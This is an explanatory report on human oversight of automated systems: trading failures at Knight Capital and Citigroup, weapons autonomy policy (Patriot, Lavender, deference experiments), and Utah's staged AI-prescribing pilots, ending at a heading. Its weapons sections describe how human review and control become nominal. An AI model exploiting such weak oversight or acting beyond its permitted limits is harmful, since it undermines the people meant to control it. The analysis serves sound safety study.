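Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the trading in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

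The fault began with Power Peg, an old function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in its order router. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. On the seven updated servers the setting now started the new function, but on the eighth it still started Power Peg.

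From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen sent no alerts and didn't display the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

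The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because it was the most recent change. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is a sensible response to many software failures. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. Its eventual loss came to about $10 million per minute of trading. Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

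Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit could have stopped the router almost immediately. A limit that low might also have interrupted ordinary business, since the account had other uses, but Knight had chosen the amount.

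The firm had also missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had hard limits that could stop orders, and they blocked more than half of a huge erroneous one. Two UK regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), investigated what happened to the rest. The FCA's account is in its *Final Notice* (2024).

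A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created an order for $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader then checked a field that should have shown the order's value. Its price feed was down, so the software had substituted a price of minus one and the field read −58,000,000, which looked right apart from the sign. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

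A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The trader dismissed the other 646 by clicking "Override soft warnings" once, without having to scroll through them. One of these soft warnings concerned the total size of the order, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data.

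A final box then correctly displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, but the trader clicked "OK". So the hidden warnings can't fully explain the error. The trader had just seen what looked like confirmation of the right amount. Traders were also used to the earlier pop-up. After a smaller incident in 2020, one of them had told the bank that it often appeared because of problems with data.

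| What stopped the orders | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks when the trader entered the order | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspension after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. London had no hard limit on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order.

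The staff monitoring the trading didn't catch the mistake. The responsible team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk's staff were phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team reported the problem by email at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

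The trader noticed at 09:07, while checking something else, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. By then, 14 minutes after selling began, the software had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the regulators fined its London arm a total of £61.6 million. The damage could have been far worse if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the whole day.

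### What the rules require

The SEC adopted its market access rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), before Knight's failure. The rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to automatically reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

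That version of the rule doesn't mention a kill switch or prescribe how to test software. The SEC still found that Knight had breached its general duty to manage risk, partly because staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, before the failure, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The reviews behind it had never covered whether the router could malfunction.

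The EU's technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more specific, and the UK applies a version of it too. Firms must do the following:

- Block orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages they send to an exchange.
- Disable a strategy after a preset number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
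- Test algorithms away from the live market, have a designated person authorise their release, and check each year that systems can handle twice their recent peak volume.
- Have both the trader and an independent risk team monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds.
- Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately.

The rule on repeated executions addresses the kind of fault that Knight had. Five seconds is quick for an alert, but at Knight's average pace the router would have added about $12 million of positions in that time, so the automatic limits have to act first.

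The last requirement is the kill switch. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has explained that a firm must be able to withdraw every order with a single decision. Even with a kill switch, Knight would have had to sell whatever it had bought before someone used the switch.

Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders, and compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can use the kill switch. Under the regulation, each firm decides in its own policy who may use the switch and when. A compliance officer might therefore have the right to object to a trade but not the power to stop it.

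The regulation allows firms to release an order that a limit has blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must verify the release and a designated person must authorise it. This is much stricter than Citigroup's pop-up, which let the person who made the mistake dismiss 646 warnings at once.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Firms now generally have preset limits, but supervisors are less satisfied with how well firms test and understand them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Some firms had outdated policies or unsophisticated tests, and some controls had no clear owner. Some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked, which made them less able to use their authority to challenge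 traders. The regulator required two firms to give formal assurances of improvement, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

The findings were similar across the EU. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a 2024 check that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but these varied widely and were "not always robust".

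The FCA's published findings don't mention AI. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, ESMA's guidance says that it expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their yearly self-assessments, although the technical standard itself doesn't refer to AI.

The existing rules would cover many AI agents. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic whenever software determines a detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader authorises the order before it goes out. An agent that chose any of these details would need the same limits and kill switch as an older program. An agent that only suggested trades for a person to carry out by hand would fall outside the rules.

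Hard limits should work as well on AI agents as on other software, because they check the order rather than the reasoning behind it. Testing is harder. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. An agent built on another company's language model could change in this way whenever the supplier updates the model.

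### Why limits suit trading, and what they miss

Preset limits suit trading because potential losses are in money and a firm can count its positions. Every order has a quantity and usually a price, which software can check against a limit before the firm sends the order. A coding agent's command to delete a folder has no comparable number, which is partly why developers use approval prompts instead.

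Refusing an order is also usually a safe fallback, since the firm only misses a trade. But it can do harm when trades depend on each other. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase in time but didn't notice the rejected sale until the market had closed. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

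A lower limit catches more errors but also blocks more large orders that clients want. New York's $4 billion limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it would have allowed one 60 times larger than the trader intended, or one for the $1.4 billion that Citigroup actually sold. To catch errors below the limit, a firm still needs other controls, such as a limit based on a stock's normal trading volume or a second person who examines the order.

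Firms also need to stop traders from changing the limits that restrain them without approval. On another Citigroup system, traders changed the maximum order size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised it. In March 2020 the bank had also raised the threshold for suspending trading in a stock from a 5 per cent price move to 15 per cent, because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the error two years later. The original threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

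A firm's limits mainly protect the firm, and its orders can damage the market without breaching those limits. For example, a trader can manipulate prices with small orders, so EU rules require separate surveillance for manipulation. Several firms can also cause a crash together while each stays within its own limits.

### Halting a whole market

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An investment company was selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures through an algorithm that set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and rapidly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Researchers still disagree about how much the algorithm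 and the high-frequency programs each contributed to the crash.

Market-wide halts stop trading for every firm at once. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless the end of the day is near. At 20 per cent, the market closes for the day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020. European exchanges run their own safeguards, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to have mechanisms to manage volatility.

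A halt can take effect before anyone knows whose software is at fault. This is an advantage, because Citigroup's own staff were searching the news for the cause of a fall that coincided with their bank's selling. But the thresholds have to be wide enough to allow ordinary bad days, and a fall of just over 4 per cent, like the one in Europe that morning, wouldn't trigger the American halt.

The prospect of a halt can also change how people trade. In January 2016 China introduced a trading halt at 5 per cent and an early close at 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and critics argued that investors were rushing to sell before they lost the chance. China suspended the system the same week.

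## Weapons and the human decision to use force

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. People still decide to build, deploy and activate such a weapon, so the debate is about which later decisions they must also make. A trading firm can usually refuse a suspicious order and lose only a trade, but an air-defence crew has no fallback that is safe for everyone, because holding fire may spare a friendly aircraft or let an enemy missile through.

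### From finding a target to striking it

US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They detect something, determine its exact location, follow it, choose a weapon and get approval, strike, and check the result. A person can make several kinds of decision during these steps.

| What a person decides | Example | What the weapon may then do alone |
|---|---|---|
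| The class of target | Attack only air-defence radars | Choose which radar, and when |
| The area and time | Search this valley for the next two hours | Attack anything in the class within those limits |
| The individual target | Attack this lorry | Steer to the lorry and hit it |
| Whether to abort | Call off an attack under way | Finish the attack unless someone objects in time |

Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the radar. Its operators choose the class of target and the area, but not the particular radar. An officer who picks out an individual lorry has more control, provided the officer has enough time and information to identify it. The ability to abort an attack is of little use if jamming has cut the link to the weapon.

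Software can also influence a decision that a person formally makes. An officer might approve every strike on a list of targets that a program drew up, without seeing the evidence for any target.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the directive's first version in 2012, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations.

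The Arms Control Association points out that neither version explains what level of judgement is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify it. The US government defended the flexibility in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that no single level suits every weapon and situation. This is correct, but the flexibility also makes the standard hard to fail.

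Other parts of the directive are easier to check. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Its controls must show what it is doing and how to deactivate it. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before deployment.

Weapons that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers don't need this review, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the directive came out that it doesn't ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

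Many other states demand meaningful human control instead. The difference between judgement and control matters most after launch. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for tanks for three hours, and the link fails as a refugee convoy enters the area. The commander exercised judgement at launch but no longer has control. The US wording might allow this if the Pentagon considered that level of judgement appropriate. A requirement for meaningful human control might allow it too, depending on the definition, since the tracking and tracing conditions don't require a person to approve each attack.

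The International Committee of the Red Cross made more specific demands in 2021. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and on any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on where, how long and on what scale forces may use them. It also wanted forces to keep these weapons away from civilians, supervise them and be able to step in. Several of these limits resemble those in the Pentagon's directive, but the Red Cross wants them in international law, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

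The Pentagon is already rewriting the directive. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave it 90 days to make the update and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego that asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and civilians. The same month, a Senate committee endorsed a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Putting that phrase into law would make it harder to remove, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't spell out what such judgement would look like.

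### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies the objects on its radar and recommends targets. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence published its inquiry findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed their battery was under attack. The aircraft also failed to identify itself electronically as friendly, probably because of a power fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

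The inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models used worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

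This crew had a human in the loop, with the authority to refuse and more time than most people spend on an approval prompt. But they had almost no information to check the classification against. Waiting was a good choice only in hindsight, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

The second loss, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, apparently because of interference between radars. The battery's headquarters ordered the crew to ready the launchers, which was not an order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In principle the crew could still have intervened, but only if they realised in time that readying the launchers would fire them.

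The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the system's largely automatic operation, training that encouraged crews to trust the software, and poor identification of friendly aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) likewise describes a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

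The board also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A test made up mostly of enemy missiles would give crews far too much confidence in the system.

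### Lavender

Patriot crews had to judge objects in the air within a minute, and Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly took even less time to judge named people, using recommendations from a program called Lavender. The main account, *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and looked for similar features in other people, such as being in a chat group with a known militant. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people. The army reportedly approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred identifications and finding about 90 per cent correct.

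One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would not have been militants. Checking that a target is a man would catch hardly any of these mistakes, because a policeman or a militant's brother would also pass. Journalists have reported similarly brief reviews of insurance claims, but claimants can appeal.

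The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The denial seems to conflict with a 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Israel's signals-intelligence unit described using machine learning to find militants. But he also said that people made the decisions, and the lecture doesn't establish how the army used Lavender in the war that began later that year.

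The officers' accounts broadly agree, and the *Guardian* also published them. But nobody outside the army has been able to inspect the program, its error rate or the records of its use. It is also unclear how many strikes relied on Lavender, or whether the 20-second review was typical. The army could help settle the matter by releasing records of how long officers spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

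If the account is accurate, the human was in the loop but had very little control. The US directive would not clearly prevent this, because it covers weapon systems, and a program that only recommends targets to an officer isn't obviously a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would bring such programs under the directive.

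### Two experiments on machine advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them. Participants played drone operators and watched a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking the target as an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the target, heard a robot's opinion, and could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

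The robot's opinions were random, but the researchers had warned participants only that it could be wrong. According to the University of California, Merced, where the study took place, participants reversed their answers about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. A physically present robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and the most humanlike version was only modestly more persuasive than the least humanlike.

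Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each person practised telling friendly military aircraft from enemy ones, then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, parts of which were hidden. In most rounds an AI program or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was equally likely to be right or wrong. The researchers varied whether participants were told that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still in training.

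People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure can't be compared directly with the two-thirds in the robot study, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, which would have been about half of them. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in nearly half of those rounds.

The switching rate also depended on how much people knew about AI. After adjustment for other factors, people with the least background in AI switched in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching may often have been sensible in this experiment. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right,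 when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser that had supposedly had extensive training.

Neither experiment tested working weapon crews. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently. That argument seems hasty. A trained operator should do much better than guessing, and in the experiment people who did well during practice switched less often. Operators also learn a system's faults over months, and they know that a wrong answer could kill someone.

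Training does not always make people defer less to a machine. The Patriot crew had learned to trust their system, and they had far more at stake than any participant in the experiments. The experiments give good evidence that people defer to an unfamiliar machine when they are unsure, but they don't show how often a trained crew would. Commanders could measure that by slipping false classifications into exercises and counting how many the crew rejected.

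People may also defer to AI less on moral questions than on judgments about what they have seen. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, even when they agreed with its advice. An officer might therefore resist a machine's recommendation to accept civilian deaths but readily believe its mistaken report that no civilians are nearby.

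### The case for involving people less

Some attacks are too fast for a person to approve each response. A missile detected 20 kilometres from a ship and approaching at 700 metres per second will arrive in under 29 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator has less than three seconds for each. Requiring individual approval would leave the crew almost undefended, so even the cautious US directive makes an exception for this kind of defence.

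This argument is convincing for a ship in open water, where almost anything approaching at that speed is a weapon. It is weaker in crowded airspace, and in both Patriot losses the supposed missile was a friendly aircraft. People can still decide when to turn on the automatic mode, how narrowly to define a threat, and which routes friendly aircraft should take. Bainbridge gave similar advice for industrial plants that can fail within seconds.

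Lost communications are a harder problem. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Some drones can now lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and steer themselves over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A military that insists on a constant link may lose most of its drones and put its pilots in more danger.

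But a human operator still selects the individual target for this kind of drone, so the US directive would count it as semi-autonomous. The pilot loses only the power to abort if a civilian appears in the final seconds. Letting a drone search for new targets after the link fails would give up more human control, and the drone could instead return or crash somewhere harmless. If a weapon starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact, an enemy can also decide when human control ends by jamming the link.

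The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually make fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do, because they don't panic or seek revenge and can hold fire even at the risk of their own destruction. Human soldiers do make terrible mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemies were approaching. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

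Ramos nevertheless opposes removing people from these decisions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but thinks that close combat requires a grasp of intent and context that machines lack. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. His own case supports his more modest suggestion that AI could have compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions while he kept the decision. It doesn't really support the claim that human judgement is better, since his own judgement failed.

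A low error rate in trials is not enough to justify using an autonomous weapon on a city street, even if soldiers make more mistakes on average. A fault in shared software could appear in every weapon that uses it, while a soldier's mistake usually affects only that soldier's unit. Enemies would also look for ways to trigger the fault, for instance by disguising themselves as something the software ignores. And commanders can't meaningfully take responsibility for a weapon's choice of targets if they can't predict it. These objections don't rule out autonomous weapons in every setting.

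### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over who sets these limits reached the courts. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US military, but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and a $200 million contract collapsed. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk.

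Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't dependable enough, but accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. The Pentagon's insistence on lawful use doesn't address this concern, because US policy permits fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. Still, an elected government can reasonably resist letting a supplier decide how it fights.

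On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products posed no meaningful security threat and that the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

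A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting, a ruling that *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) calls a victory for President Trump. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting. This court doesn't hear appeals from California, so its ruling was not a direct reversal of Lin's decision. Both cases concerned the government's power over a supplier, and neither court decided how much human control a weapon needs.

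A supplier's refusal is a hard limit in the sense that officers in the field can't override it, but it lasts only until the military finds another supplier. It also wouldn't have prevented what the officers described in Gaza, where a person approved every strike.

Militaries already use AI widely in this supporting role. In February 2024, US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that AI had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria earlier that month, and that people checked its suggestions at each step. The Pentagon hasn't published figures showing whether such checks are thorough or take 20 seconds each.

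### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties can adopt new rules only if they all agree. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

*UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites the *Guardian* as reporting that more than 100 states wanted new law on autonomous weapons, and that seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a binding treaty within a year. The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead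 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which might not be legally binding.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from both the United States and Russia. The consensus rule lets one country block the rest, so this outcome is a poor measure of how much states disagree. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster bombs, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join.

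The talks will continue until 2028, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together and expand them quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

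## Clinical AI and staged autonomy in prescribing

Staged autonomy means loosening human review in steps as a system builds a record. Mild conditions are a good place to try it, because a patient who gets the wrong acne cream can usually stop using it before it does much harm. Utah is trying staged autonomy with both renewals and new prescriptions. In early 2026 one company's AI began renewing common medications there, with a doctor approving each renewal at first. In October another company's AI began writing new prescriptions for acne.

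Practising medicine in Utah normally requires a licence, which software can't hold. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from some state rules for a year while it collects data on whether the service is safe and useful.

### Acne prescriptions in three stages

Nolla Health, a New York company, runs the acne service. An adult with mild to moderate acne fills in a questionnaire and photographs their face, and the AI recommends a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's clinicians take over when a patient needs other medication or isn't getting the results they want.

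The short drug list is a hard limit. Even if the AI badly misjudges a patient, it can't prescribe an opioid or isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that causes severe birth defects.

Human review then loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For roughly the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
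3. After that, a physician regularly checks a sample.

Published accounts differ on the review schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as promising reviews "at least weekly" in the second stage and a 10 per cent sample each month in the third. The company also says that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. A weekly review could leave someone using the wrong cream for several days. That delay is tolerable for acne but wouldn't be for a heart drug.

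To reach the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95 per cent agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Even in the last stage, a physician must review every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Patients who buy the $4.99 subscription can still sue if they are injured, but the agreement doesn't settle who would win.

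### Renewing 191 medications

In the older pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a national prescription network for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal marked as coming from an AI.

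The AI must pass a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, a newer prescription or signs of complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists are well placed to do this because they have professional training, see the renewal before the patient takes the drug, and don't work for Doctronic.

| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
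|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Acne treatments for the skin | 191 common medications |
| Physician approves each prescription | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Roughly the next 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physician checks a sample | 10 per cent a month, according to the company | 5 to 10 per cent a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | 95 per cent | No figure in the agreement |

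The renewal list excludes controlled substances, but some drugs on it still carry serious risks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that it includes psychiatric medications and birth control. It also includes apixaban, which prevents blood clots. Wrongly renewing apixaban could cause serious bleeding, while wrongly refusing it could lead to a stroke, so the AI can't avoid harm simply by refusing renewals.

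Doctronic's agreement with the state lists how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark for it. Nor does it automatically return the AI to an earlier stage if performance worsens. The state can demand a plan to fix problems, change the pilot or end it at any time, so tighter review depends on an official noticing a problem and acting. A separate Utah pilot for renewing psychiatric drugs is stricter. Its review stages require more than 98 per cent and then more than 99 per cent agreement with physicians, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

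The agreement also addresses the risk of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A renewal may need a physician's name on it even if that physician never saw the case. Utah has promised not to discipline a physician who was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. This is fairer than punishing someone for a decision they couldn't influence, but it also means that, for licensing purposes, no individual answers for the renewal. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic is responsible for monitoring and maintaining the system.

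About three months after the launch, the state published early results in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk to patients as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the system's guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit. These results come from the pilot's first stage, in which a physician had to approve every renewal.

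### Objections from doctors

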